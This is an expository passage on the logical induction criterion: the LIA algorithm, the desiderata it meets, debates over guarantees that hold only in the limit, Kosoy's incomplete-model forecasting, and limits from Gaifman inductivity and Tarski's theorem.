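The coin example partly shows why. Suppose that the process does list results, that they are all heads, and that they arrive more and more slowly. A reasoner who updates on each result but treats the remaining tosses as fair will now lose real money to much the same trader. The trader still spends only a few dollars in total, and its shares pay out one after another as the results come in. On any given day, the reasoner can't tell this process from one that has stopped for good. A method that must handle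 both therefore has to value long runs of heads above their fair-coin price, as the original criterion required in the case where its strictness looked pointless.

So the criterion is not uniquely right as a test of one person's beliefs against one stream of proofs. A weaker test is at least as defensible, and a reasoner who fails the original may have done nothing wrong. The criterion is much more defensible as a test of ways of learning, because relaxing it in this way allows no additional methods to pass. LIA passes the universal test because it works from whatever list of theorems it receives. The test also excludes programs whose programmers knew in advance which theorems were coming and wrote in suitable prices.

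The change weakens the analogy with coherence. One can check whether a set of probabilities is coherent by looking at the set, but applying the universal criterion requires considering how the reasoner would have responded to proofs that never arrived.

### Can a computer meet it?

The existence of a computable logical inductor is the safest part of the argument because it is a theorem. But a reasoner who meets the criterion must be less computationally limited than the traders she faces.

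Suppose that an efficient program could calculate her prices. A trader could run it to find her price for χₙ ("my price today is below 0.5"), then place a fixed order to buy if the price is below 0.5 and to sell otherwise. The rule that traders must respond smoothly to prices doesn't prevent this, because the trader calculates the price itself and its order doesn't depend on the market. It would win at least 50 cents on every such sentence, betting on one at a time to limit its risk, so she would fail the criterion.

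It follows that no efficient program is a logical inductor over a theory, like arithmetic, that can describe programs. If we restrict the traders further, a faster reasoner may be safe from them, but she will always need more computing power than they have. Protection from weaker traders may be the most she can ask for, because a trader who can predict her prices exactly is bound to beat her on questions about those prices.

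### Do the desired properties follow?

The proof of provability induction uses a trader that would profit if the prices did not reflect a pattern, and the same kind of argument works for many other patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen desiderata. They designed LIA to satisfy only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. The table gives the result for all seventeen.

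| No. | Desideratum | What it asks of the reasoner | Result for logical inductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can carry out the method | Met, by LIA |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | The beliefs she approaches obey probability and logic | Met |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Related claims get matching probabilities before proof | Met in the long run, for relations that an efficient program can list |
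| 4 | Statistical patterns | Lacking better information, she goes by how often similar claims are true | Met in the long run |
| 5 | Calibration | Claims she puts at 30% are true about 30% of the time | Met, with stronger guarantees where proofs arrive soon enough |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | She is not certain without proof | Met in the limit; individual days can break it |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | She keeps some belief in every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Met in the limit |
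| 8 | Universal inductivity | With enough time, she does as well as Solomonoff's ideal predictor | Met in the limit |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Her conditional probabilities behave well | Met: prices conditional on a new axiom still meet the criterion |
| 10 | Introspection | She knows what she believes | Met, with an error that shrinks to nothing |
| 11 | Self-trust | She expects her later beliefs to be better | Met, with an exception for paradoxical sentences |
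| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can make a Dutch book against her in practice | Met by definition, against efficient traders |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | She becomes certain of a true universal claim as she sees all its cases | Not met; impossible together with 1 and 2 |
| 14 | Efficiency | The method is fast enough to use | Not met |
| 15 | Decision rationality | She can direct her thinking to the claims that matter for a decision | Not met |
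| 16 | Counterpossible questions | She gives sensible answers about what would follow from an impossibility | Unclear |
| 17 | Old evidence | Known facts can support a newly invented theory | Unclear |

The twelve successes are not equally impressive. Coherence in the limit would be a minor achievement if only theorems mattered. A program could assign every sentence a probability of 0, search through all possible proofs, and raise a sentence's probability to 1 when it found a proof. In the limit, it would assign 1 to every theorem and 0 to every other sentence, but its probabilities for sentences it had not yet proved would be useless.

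Approximate coherence is much harder. Suppose an efficient program lists claims in groups of seven, and exactly three in each group are true, but it is very hard to tell which. A logical inductor learns to give each new group probabilities that total about 3, long before anyone can settle the individual claims. If a proof then rules out one claim, its probability falls, and the others must rise to keep the total near 3.

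Self-trust is also an achievement, because earlier results had shown that strong forms of it are impossible for systems that work by formal proof. If you ask a logical inductor how likely a claim is, assuming it will later put the claim above 95%, its answer will in the long run be at least about 95%, even if it currently gives the claim a low probability.

In several rows, "met" means something weaker than the informal wording suggests. For example, Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, forbids certainty about anything that isn't logically settled. The natural extension to mathematics is to forbid certainty without proof. A logical inductor can assign probability 0 or 1 to an unproven claim on any given day, but it cannot do so forever if the theory neither proves nor refutes the claim.

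Calibration has a similar gap. If an efficient rule selects infinitely many provable or refutable claims, the reasoner's average error on them keeps returning close to zero, but it is guaranteed to stay there only if she learns the answers quickly enough. In his slides, Critch listed calibration among the things that are less necessary for avoiding exploitation than one might think.

A logical inductor's early conditional probabilities can exceed 100%. The probability of A given B is the probability of "A and B" divided by that of B. An inductor that has not yet learned that "A and B" cannot be more probable than B might assign 0.12 to "A and B" and 0.01 to B, which would make A 1,200% likely given B. Garrabrant and colleagues cap the figure at 100% and prove that the conditional probabilities still satisfy the criterion when B is added to the axioms.

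People had asked for the ten derived properties for quite different reasons. Hintikka wanted introspection for a logic of knowledge, Savage wanted sensible betting on digits, and Gaifman was working out how probability applies to formal languages. When one short definition yields what all of them wanted, that is some evidence that it is on the right track. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point about Bayesian probability theory, which gets part of its support from the many good properties that follow from avoiding Dutch books.

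However, the ten properties are not independent confirmations, because they come largely from the same kind of trader argument. Garrabrant and colleagues also compiled the list themselves, and they doubt that introspection is always desirable, since a reasoner might reasonably know something without knowing that she knows it. Most importantly, any stricter criterion would have the same consequences, and some looser ones might too. The derivations are therefore good evidence that the criterion is strong enough, but not that it is exactly right. Critch's three question marks stand for a minimal set of conditions that would imply the same properties, which is still missing.

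Of the five desiderata that logical inductors don't clearly meet, the thirteenth weakens the argument least, because no computable method could satisfy both it and coherence in the limit. The sixteenth, giving sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, remains open. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would have mentioned unusual elliptic curves. Since the proof in 1994, logic alone permits any answer, including that 1=2. A logical inductor probably gives sensible answers before a proof arrives, because some of its plausible worlds still make the theorem false, but nobody has proved that it must.

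Efficiency and decision rationality matter more. The criterion does not address Savage's concern about the time and effort that thinking takes. It therefore implies most of the desired properties, but not the ones that a person with a deadline would care about. One can defend the argument by saying that the problem was only about which beliefs are rational, and that efficient calculation is a separate subject. That division is defensible, but not everyone who drew up the desiderata made it.

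### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

Garrabrant and colleagues expected the complaint about usefulness. They reply that LIA should be compared with Solomonoff induction, not with practical methods of calculating probabilities. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s. His predictor considers every computable hypothesis about the sequence's source, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and uses Bayes' theorem to shift the weight towards those that fit the data. Its total error exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant. No computer can run it, but the idea of combining many predictors, giving more weight to the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning.

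LIA has a similar structure. It includes every efficient trader, gives less weight to those later in its list, and lets the ones that lose money drop out. A trader's task is easier than that of one of Solomonoff's hypotheses because a trader doesn't have to predict anything. If φ and "not not φ" have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one without knowing what φ means. LIA can therefore combine many small pieces of logical knowledge, even though none of them is a model of the world.

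A logical inductor also dominates Solomonoff's predictor in a precise sense. Suppose we add to the language a series of new sentences that the axioms do not constrain, and let them stand for the successive bits of a sequence. For every finite string of bits, the probability that the inductor approaches in the limit is greater than a fixed fraction of the weight that Solomonoff's predictor gives the string, and the fraction is the same for all strings. The predictor does not dominate the inductor. The inductor keeps a positive probability for the whole infinite set of axioms of Peano arithmetic, provided they are consistent with the theory it already works from, but the predictor cannot give positive probability to the set of complete theories that extend those axioms.

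The comparison with Solomonoff induction supports the view that an ideal can be valuable even if nobody can use it directly. It also shows that the criterion covers ordinary uncertainty about the world, since a logical inductor whose basic sentences describe the pixels of a webcam image would learn to predict the webcam. The comparison does not show that practical methods will follow. Solomonoff's idea has led to useful methods, but Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in 2016 that whether theirs would do the same was an empirical question that nobody had tested.

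The domination result is also about the limit, which a logical inductor never reaches. There is a fixed bound on how much worse Solomonoff's predictor, which cannot be run, can do than a given computable predictor. LIA can be run, but no program can calculate, for every theorem, how long LIA will take to assign it a high probability.

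## Whether guarantees that hold only in the limit are enough

A logical inductor eventually prices the theorems on an easily written list near $1. It also eventually assigns a price near 10 cents to the claim that a very distant digit of π is, for example, a 7. The 2016 results give no day by which this happens. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that this is a flaw in the criterion itself. Garrabrant and colleagues had already conceded that LIA was impractical, but his complaint would also apply to a much faster logical inductor. Even if we knew that it met the criterion, we would know nothing from that about how good its beliefs were at any given time.

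### What the criterion leaves out

His argument starts from the definition of exploitation. The criterion requires only that a trader with bounded losses has some upper limit on its gains. A reasoner passes if a trader wins $5 from her in the first week and nothing after that, and she also passes if it wins a dollar a day for a trillion years and then stops.

Each good property also has its own traders. One trader profits if the theorems on a certain list keep selling below 99 cents, another if they keep selling below 99.9 cents, and others trade on different lists. To know that the reasoner has many good properties on the same day, we would have to know that all the corresponding traders had stopped winning by then. The criterion guarantees that each trader eventually stops winning, but the stopping days might keep getting later along the list of traders, so that there is no day by which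 all of them have stopped.

LIA adds trader k on day k, so on day 1,000 only the first thousand traders influence its prices. Knowing that LIA satisfies the criterion isn't enough to determine whether it has learned a particular pattern by then, or even whether the trader that would enforce that pattern has been added.

Nostalgebraist concluded that knowing an algorithm is a logical inductor doesn't let you infer anything about its behavior at any finite time. He was right, since you could overwrite the first trillion days of prices with random numbers and still have a logical inductor. His argument applies less to LIA, which is one particular algorithm and may have better properties than the criterion requires.

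### Pointwise and uniform convergence

The guarantees for logical inductors are pointwise, which is weaker than uniform. Suppose a reasoner is learning infinitely many patterns. Her convergence is pointwise if, for each pattern, there is a day after which her error on it stays below a given tolerance. It is uniform if the same day works for all the patterns. A reasoner who learns pattern k on day 2^k learns every pattern eventually, but by day 1,000,000 she has learned only 19 of them, and there is no day by which she has learned them all.

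Nostalgebraist compared two ways of finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method starts with a guess and follows the slope of the function to a better one. For x² − 2, which is zero at √2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is within about two millionths of √2. The other way is to list all fractions in an arbitrary order and try one at each step, remembering the best so far. This also converges, since there are fractions as close to √2 as you like, but the list could begin with a trillion fractions that are all greater than 100. A proof that a method converges doesn't distinguish between the two, and he thought that LIA's list of traders looked uncomfortably like the list of fractions.

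He also imagined a version of LIA that stops adding traders after day 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion 3s. This version has no protection against traders later in the list, so the proof that it meets the criterion fails. But its prices are the same as LIA's on every day anyone could live to see, so whatever is useful about those prices can't depend on meeting the criterion.

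Vanessa Kosoy, who had adapted the method to forecasting in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), gave the main reply. She pointed out that the shortened version is still protected against every trader it includes. LIA needs only one suitable trader to bring the prices of a particular list of theorems within one cent of $1, so the shortened version keeps this property if it includes that trader. Nostalgebraist answered that the published theorems cover all efficient traders, so the shortened version would keep only finitely many of infinitely many properties, and someone would have to work out which. Both points seem to me to describe the algorithm correctly, and together they suggest that its usefulness in practice depends mainly on which traders come early.

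### What a theory of this kind can promise

Kosoy thought it was normal for a theory to describe only what happens eventually. Much of complexity theory and statistical learning theory does the same. A well-known theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, about when two Bayesians with different starting beliefs come to agree, gives no rate either. Kosoy saw logical induction as a proof that certain long-run properties are possible. That was worth proving because it was not obvious, unlike the fact that trying every fraction will approach a root.

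Kosoy also expected practical methods to follow. Statistical learning theory shows that, for any family of rules of limited flexibility, choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the data works if there is enough data. Doing this exactly for neural networks is intractable in general, so people use gradient descent, which needs much less computation and worked for reasons nobody could explain at the time. She thought that logical induction might similarly have efficient related methods that work on a large natural class of problems.

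One reader doubted that a theory of ideal reasoning could be as useful here as it is in ordinary probability. They argued that we can already describe a perfect reasoner about mathematics, who knows everything that follows from the axioms, but we lack a theory of how to reason before reaching that point. This is a little unfair to logical induction, since results like provability induction describe prices before proofs are found. But those results apply only from some unknown day onwards, so the objection is still partly right.

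Kosoy argued that nobody should expect uniform convergence. If two hypotheses make the same predictions until a very late date, no reasoner can tell them apart before then, and people also take longer to notice complicated patterns than simple ones. Another participant, who used logical induction in research, argued that even the most obvious uniform guarantee is impossible, namely that after some day no trader can increase its money by more than, say, 1%.

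Suppose a reasoner can't calculate six consecutive digits of π because their position is too remote. She has no reason to prefer any of the million possibilities, so she prices a bet that pays $1 if a given one is correct at about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Some efficient trader has the correct six digits written into its program and can turn $1 into about $1 million. A different trader can do the same with the next six digits. The reasoner has made no mistake, so it would be unreasonable to require that no trader ever makes money after a certain day.

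The same participant added that a single efficient trader can check an ever-growing set of sentences for coherence, follow many statistical patterns and search for proofs in several ways. A reasoner that resists a few good traders may therefore have quite good beliefs, even though it has yet to face infinitely many others.

Nostalgebraist was not persuaded. Efficient traders and exploitation were new ideas in the 2016 paper, and he thought that if the natural way of strengthening the guarantee turned out to be impossible, the framework might be describing the problem at the wrong level of detail.

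### Putting simple traders first

The order in which LIA goes through traders might supply the finite-time guarantees that the criterion lacks. Garrabrant and colleagues left this order open, and they note that LIA's running time is not well defined until someone chooses an order for both traders and fractions. Kosoy proposed listing short programs first or giving them more weight, on the usual grounds that simple patterns are more likely to matter. A computer can do this because every trader on LIA's list has a time limit.

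Nostalgebraist compared this with a method by the statistician Vladimir Vapnik for deciding how complicated a formula to fit to data. Vapnik sorts formulas into families and starts with the least flexible. The mathematical bound on how wrong a family's predictions might be depends on its flexibility, so the theory gives a reason for the order. LIA's order has no such justification. Kosoy replied that Vapnik's method works well only because of something we already believe about the world. We try low-degree polynomials first because most real curves are fairly smooth, and we could choose traders on similar grounds, or select them to suit a particular field.

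He had no objection to trying this and was not especially pessimistic about a fast version of LIA with a well-chosen order of traders. But a theorem that holds for every order also holds for one that begins with a trillion useless traders, so if a particular order worked well, the reason would be the order and not the theorem. Kosoy agreed that resistance to traders is too weak a property by itself, though she considered it a necessary first step. At that time she knew of no proof of the stronger properties she hoped for.

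### How much a trader can win

One kind of guarantee, a bound on each trader's total winnings, does hold on every day. The bound differs from trader to trader. Learning theory has similar results, which bound how many mistakes a method makes but not when it makes them. For LIA, the bound on winnings follows from the proof that it meets the logical induction criterion.

In that proof, LIA's firm combines budgeted copies of traders, and the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(-k-b). The copies can lose the firm at most $2 in total, and the firm gains less than $1 in total in every world.

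Suppose one copy is $G ahead in some plausible world. It adds G × 2^(-k-b) to the firm's worth, and the other copies can subtract at most $2. Since the total is below $1, G × 2^(-k-b) is less than 3, so G is less than 3 × 2^(k+b). If the trader's own losses never reach $b, its copy makes the same trades as the original from day k onwards, so this bound also applies to the trader itself, not counting anything it won before day k.

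For the fiftieth trader with a budget of $1, the limit is 3 × 2^51, or about $6.8 × 10^15. An error worth 10 cents a day to this trader could therefore last about 6.8 × 10^16 days. A computer that ran a million of LIA's days every second would need more than 2,000 years to get through them. This is an upper bound, and LIA may correct the error much sooner, for example because several other traders profit from it too.

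The ceiling is also much less worrying if the trader places larger orders. Suppose the reasoner prices φ and its negation at a total of 90 cents. A trader that buys one share of each every day makes 10 cents a day. But the pair carries no risk, so the trader can buy more shares of each without using up any of its budget.

Let g be the gap between $1 and the total price, and suppose the fiftieth trader orders 2^n × g shares of each sentence on day n. It gains 2^n × g² that day and never loses money. Its total winnings can't exceed 3 × 2^51, so the gap is at most about 8 cents on day 60 and a quarter of a cent on day 70. The same formula seemed to allow an error to last for nearly 190 trillion years, but here it implies that LIA fixes the error within about three weeks of the trader's arrival. However, the calculation works only if such a trader is fiftieth on the list, and the criterion doesn't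 specify its position.

Bets on unproved theorems are riskier, so the trader can't just increase its orders, but it can reinvest its winnings. Suppose it starts with $1, spends everything on the next theorem from its list that costs 90 cents or less, waits for the proof, and repeats. Its money grows by at least 11% each time. If it is the fiftieth trader, its copy with a budget of $2 can never win more than about $1.4 × 10^16, which it would reach after roughly 350 bets. So LIA can underprice those theorems at most about 350 times while the trader has money available. But each proof can take arbitrarily long, so we still don't know when the mistakes will end.

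The ceiling also depends on the weights, which Garrabrant and colleagues chose to make the proof simple. Kosoy's forecaster uses weights that shrink more slowly. The kth gambler, her equivalent of a trader, has the weight 1/k², and its copy with budget b has the further weight 1/b³. Together, all the copies can lose at most π⁴/36, or about $2.71. Her forecaster also sets its probabilities exactly, so the combined gambler can't gain anything. The fiftieth gambler, with a budget of $1, can therefore win at most $2.71 × 2,500, or about $6,800.

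The difference is even greater further down the list. If programs are listed in order of length, even a 20-bit program can be about the millionth, because there are over a million strings of 20 bits. With LIA's weights, the ceiling for the millionth trader with a budget of $1 is a number with about 300,000 digits. With Kosoy's weights, it is about $2.7 trillion. Both ceilings are too high to reassure someone who has to bet soon, but the first comes from a convenient choice of weights and doesn't show that traders need to win that much before LIA learns from them.

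### No program can supply the deadlines

Another participant in the discussion objected that Kosoy's comparison with complexity theory was too generous. An algorithm whose running time grows like n^12 is too slow to use, but it is reasonable to hope for a better one. An exponential-time algorithm gives no such hope if the problem is known to have no polynomial-time solution. The participant thought that logical induction resembled the second case, except that the obstacle was computability and not just speed.

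Garrabrant and colleagues prove the underlying result. Suppose a program took a sentence φ and a tolerance, such as 5 cents, and returned a day after which the price of φ would always be within that tolerance of $1 if φ is a theorem. If φ is not a theorem, the program could return any day.

You could use this program to find out whether any given sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One looks through all possible proofs for a proof of φ. The other tries smaller and smaller tolerances and later and later days, looking for a missed deadline, meaning a day when the deadline for a tolerance has passed and φ is still priced too low for that tolerance.

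If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds, and the search for a missed deadline finds nothing because the deadlines are correct. If φ is not a theorem, there is no proof to find, but the price of φ approaches some number below $1, such as 97 cents, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of an unprovable sentence in the limit. A price of 97 cents is within a tolerance of 5 cents, but with a tolerance of 1 cent the price is too low on every late enough day, so the second search finds a missed deadline.

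So exactly one of the searches succeeds, and which one it is reveals whether φ is a theorem. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this for every sentence of a theory that can describe computer programs, so no program can compute the deadlines.

The objector's version of this argument applies even to a single, generous tolerance. Suppose a program could compute how long to wait until any given price was within 5 cents of its final value. Every theorem has a final price of $1 and every refutable sentence has a final price of $0. You could wait that long, check each sentence's price once, and use 50 cents as the cutoff to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. Logicians have proved that no program can separate the two if the theory is consistent.

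These results give no reason to prefer a rival to logical induction that has the same basic properties. The proof about deadlines requires only that a program can calculate the prices, that the prices of theorems approach $1, and that the prices of other sentences don't. Any method with those three properties will take unpredictably long to bring the prices of some theorems close to $1.

The proofs also concern all sentences at once, and some families of questions are easier. For example, we can calculate in advance how long it could take to compute the 87,653rd digit of π, so the proofs don't rule out deadlines for claims about particular digits. A version of LIA limited to a field in which we know how to answer every question might come with deadlines, although someone would have to prove them.

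The objector accepted that a probability might be worth taking seriously long before it was close to its final value. Logical inductors learn that roughly 10% of certain claims about π are true while the individual claims are still unsettled. But the theorem about those frequencies also holds only in the limit. The ceiling on a trader's winnings partially answers the objection because it holds on every day. For bets on unproved theorems, though, it limits how many mistakes the inductor makes, not how many days they last, and no program can calculate from a sentence alone how long its proof might take.

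### Forecasting the world instead of theorems

Kosoy was less interested in mathematical claims than in forecasting, which means predicting the rest of a sequence from the observations so far. One approach assumes that some hypothesis on a list completely describes the source of the observations. Kosoy considers this unrealistic because it requires the world to be simpler than the forecaster. Another assumes nothing about the source and guarantees only that the forecaster will do about as well as the best hypothesis on the list, but this guarantee is usually good only for short-term forecasts.

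Her alternative is the incomplete model, which describes some features of the source and leaves the others open. One such model might specify only that every second observation repeats the one before. Another might describe a sensor that shows 0, 1 or 2 and gives a random reading 30% of the time, so each reading has a probability of at least 10% whatever the sensor is measuring. Formally, an incomplete model is a set of probability distributions over infinite sequences that contains every mixture of its members.

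Her main theorem is that for any list of incomplete models, even an infinite one, there is a single forecaster that learns all the true ones. If the source satisfies a model on the list, then with probability 1 the distance between the forecasts and the model shrinks to zero. This holds no matter how complicated the parts are that the model leaves open, even if an adversary who has seen the forecasts chooses them. The distance puts less weight on the remote future, and whoever sets up the forecaster decides how far ahead its forecasts need to be reliable.

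The proof uses gamblers who bet against the forecaster. Suppose that under the true model the next observation will repeat the last one, but the forecaster gives this only a 60% chance. A gambler who pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the observation repeats will make money. More generally, whenever a forecast lies outside the set of distributions that the model allows, some bet is fair by the forecaster's probabilities but favorable under every distribution in the set. Kosoy shows that, for any list of gamblers, some forecaster prevents each of them from making unlimited gains with limited debts. If that forecaster kept violating a true model, the model's gamblers would make such gains, so its forecasts have to approach the model.

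This extends the central idea of logical induction well beyond mathematics and shows that it doesn't depend on how proofs arrive. It doesn't answer nostalgebraist, who thought the lack of a convergence rate mattered even more in forecasting, because the theorem gives no such rate. Kosoy also sets aside how much computation the forecaster would need. In the discussion she guessed that one could prove an upper bound on the forecaster's total error over time, which would depend on the weight of the model's gamblers. This would be closer to what nostalgebraist wanted, because it would rule out long runs of bad forecasts for models near the top of the list.

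### Running the algorithm

LIA's other difficulty is the amount of computation it needs each day. Garrabrant and colleagues expected a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to calculate its prices for day n and how quickly those prices approach their final values, but left the details as an open problem.

Alex Flint wrote a working version of the algorithm to accompany a guide for software engineers. The code, Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python*, is written for simplicity rather than efficiency. For each update, the user supplies a trading algorithm and a sentence to treat as true from then on. The program doesn't go through all possible traders, because that would make even a small test impractical. Its prices are therefore protected only against exploitation by the traders the user has supplied, and the user must choose their order.

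A short example in the documentation makes two updates. After the first, the price of "the sky is blue" is 1 and the price of "the sky is blue or the sky is green" is 0, although the second sentence follows from the first. After the next update, the prices are 0 and 1, which is coherent. The criterion allows any prices over the first few days, including these, but nobody would want to act on them.

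Flint found that the work grows exponentially in three ways. First, the program must search for prices. With ten sentences and prices in steps of a tenth of a cent, there are about 10^30 possible price lists, and a computer checking a billion per second could need more than 30 trillion years. Second, the program must check each list against the possible combinations of true and false, up to 1,024 for ten sentences. Third, the step that keeps traders within their budgets copies each trader's formula a number of times that grows exponentially with the number of sentences.

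A cleverer search might avoid some of this. The researcher who explained why uniform guarantees are impossible was doubtful, because LIA has to find a fixed point every day, which is very hard when all you know about the traders is that they respond continuously to prices. The researcher thought a practical algorithm was unlikely to look much like a logical inductor. *Logical Inductors as Proof Search*, a speculative note, is more hopeful. It compares the traders and the price-setting step to two phases of an automated search for proofs, and suggests that reworking logical induction as such a search could lead to an efficient implementation.

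An efficient implementation would reduce the computation LIA needs for each day, but not the number of days it needs before its prices are good. No program can compute that number for a sentence whose status is unknown.

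## Sentences that no proof settles

Most of the results so far concern sentences that a proof or calculation will eventually settle. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some sentences neither proved nor refuted. For Peano arithmetic, one such sentence, C, states that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that no contradiction can be proved from its axioms. Nearly all mathematicians believe that these axioms are true of the whole numbers. If they are, C is true, and Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute it.

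C amounts to the claim that, for every n, no contradiction has a proof of at most n characters. Each case is a theorem, because a program can check every string of that length or shorter and find no such proof. A logical inductor learns any easily written list of theorems, including this one, so its price for the nth case on day n approaches $1 as n grows. But C itself is never proved, and its price approaches a number strictly between $0 and $1.

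The price of C can't approach 0, because a trader with $1 could then exploit the prices. The trader buys two shares in C when the price falls below 1/4, four when it falls below 1/16, eight when it falls below 1/64, and so on, spending less than $1 in total. If the price kept falling towards 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares. No proof ever refutes C, so there is always a plausible world in which C is true and each share is worth $1. A similar trader in the negation of C keeps the price of C from approaching $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism. How close the final price can get to 0 or $1 depends on how complicated the sentence is.

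All of this depends on the axioms. The standard axioms of set theory prove C, so a logical inductor that receives its theorems from set theory ends up certain of C, but it is permanently unsure whether set theory is consistent.

### Gaifman's demand

In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who eventually sees every case of a true universal claim should approach certainty about it. *Logical Induction* lists this as Gaifman inductivity. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and his co-authors use a stronger, formal version, which requires the probability of "for every x, ψ(x)" to equal the greatest lower bound of the probabilities of finite lists of cases, such as "ψ(0) and ψ(1) and ψ(2)". Every finite list of cases of C has probability 1 in the limit, so under this condition C would have to get 1 too.

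The demand looks natural if the objects form a sequence and each has a name. "All swans are white" then just means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that the formal version of the demand follows from the ordinary laws of probability if we assume that every object has a name.

They also show that no program can calculate, or even approach, a coherent set of probabilities over Peano arithmetic that obeys Gaifman's condition for every sentence, however many layers of "for every" and "there is" the sentence has. If a simple claim of the form "there is an x such that ..." is true, Peano arithmetic can prove it from an example, so it gets probability 1. The argument extends to claims with more layers. If "there is an x such that ψ(x)" is true, some case ψ(k) is true and already has probability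 1, so the whole claim does too. If it is false, every case has probability 0, so every finite list of alternatives has probability 0, and the whole claim gets 0 by Gaifman's condition. Negation swaps 1 and 0. Repeating these steps for each layer gives every true sentence 1 and every false one 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so no formula can define these probabilities either, whereas a formula could define any probabilities that a program can calculate or approach.

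The demand is still too strong if it applies only to universal claims whose cases a computer can check. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed this at a workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their report in December 2014. If a computable reasoner becomes certain of every true claim of this kind and her beliefs are coherent in a weak sense, she must give arbitrarily low final probabilities to some short true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...".

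A sentence about her own prices shows how this happens. Let L be the sentence "for every k, the price of L is below 1/k on some day after day k". Suppose L is false. Then for some k, her price for L is at least 1/k on every day after day k. This is a true universal claim, and anyone can check its cases by running her program, so she becomes certain of it. But it contradicts L, so her price for L must approach 0 and eventually fall below 1/k. This is a contradiction, so L is true. Her price for L therefore gets arbitrarily close to 0 again and again. If her prices converge, her price for L converges to 0, and she becomes certain that a true sentence is false. No proof from true axioms supports this certainty, because true axioms can't refute a true sentence.

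This is why no computable method can combine Gaifman inductivity with non-dogmatism and even a weak form of coherence. Logical inductors are non-dogmatic, so they are not Gaifman inductive. For a logical inductor, L is false, and there is some k for which "the price of L is at least 1/k on every day after day k" is true. Another case of this claim is confirmed each day after day k, but the inductor never becomes certain of the claim.

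### A limit on reasoners, or a gap in the criterion

No computable reasoner whose probabilities converge and are coherent in the limit can give every true universal claim a final probability of at least, say, 0.9, let alone become certain of them all.

A day is *settled* for a sentence if the sentence's price never again differs by more than 10 cents from its price that day. Let H be the sentence "on the first settled day for H, its price is below 50 cents". Prices converge, so H has a first settled day. Suppose it is day 700 and the price that day is 40 cents. Then the universal claim that H's price never again moves more than 10 cents from 40 cents is true. This claim, together with some finite checks on earlier days, implies H, so by coherence its final price can't be higher than H's. H's final price is at most 50 cents, so the true claim's final price is too. If the price on day 700 is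 70 cents instead, the corresponding claim implies that H is false. H's final price is then at least 60 cents, so the claim's final price is at most 40 cents. Whatever H's price on the first settled day, the true claim's final price is at most 60 cents.

So every computable reasoner with coherent final beliefs remains far from certain of some true universal claims, and this is not a fault of logical induction in particular. But the argument uses unusual claims about the reasoner's own prices. It doesn't rule out a reasoner giving C 99.9%, or becoming certain of C by adding it to her axioms. If a logical inductor's final price for C is 1%, the impossibility results don't show that such a low price was unavoidable.

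It is harder to say whether a price of 1% would be a mistake. Mathematicians are confident of C partly because the axioms are obviously true on their picture of the whole numbers, and partly because stronger theories that they also accept prove it. A reasoner who knows only the proofs from Peano arithmetic has neither reason. She can prove individual cases of C, and these are better evidence than they look, because a false universal claim has a false case. If every case of C is provable and the axioms are true, C must be true. But on any given day she has proved only some of the cases. Gaifman thought her confidence should grow towards certainty anyway, whereas the criterion requires only that she not rule C out.

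### How far two logical inductors can disagree

Changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether the criterion is met, so two logical inductors can disagree about C on any given day. This disagreement need not last, because a final price depends only on what happens later. We have to change how the prices are set to get a lasting disagreement.

It is enough to add one more trader to LIA's firm, with full weight and no budget, which orders 0.99 − p shares of C when the price is p. It buys when the price is below 99 cents and sells when it is above. Each share it buys gains 1 − p if C is true and loses p if C is false. With a weight of 99% on C being true and 1% on C being false, the average gain per share is 0.99 − p, so the trader's average worth grows each day by (0.99 − p)², the square of the distance between the price and 99 cents.

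The extra trader's worth stays below $3 in every plausible world, because the whole firm gains less than $1 and its budgeted copies lose at most $2. Both outcomes always remain plausible, so the average also stays below $3, and the squares of the gaps between the price and 99 cents must add up to less than 3. The price of C therefore approaches 99 cents. The extra trader can lose money if C is false, but never more than $297, so the proof that no efficient trader exploits the prices still works with a larger constant. Replacing 0.99 with 0.01 gives a logical inductor whose price for C approaches 1 cent. These seem to have been the first logical inductors for which anyone knew the final price of a particular unsettled sentence.

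The same method works for any finite list of unsettled sentences. Whatever coherent probabilities you choose for them, there is a logical inductor whose final prices are as close to those probabilities as you like.

No logical inductor gives a positive final probability to all the truths of arithmetic holding at once. If one gave this a probability of 5%, some finite set of true sentences would rule out enough alternatives to raise it above 50%, given those sentences. A sentence would then be true exactly when its final probability, given the same set, was above 50%. The inductor's prices could therefore be used to define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

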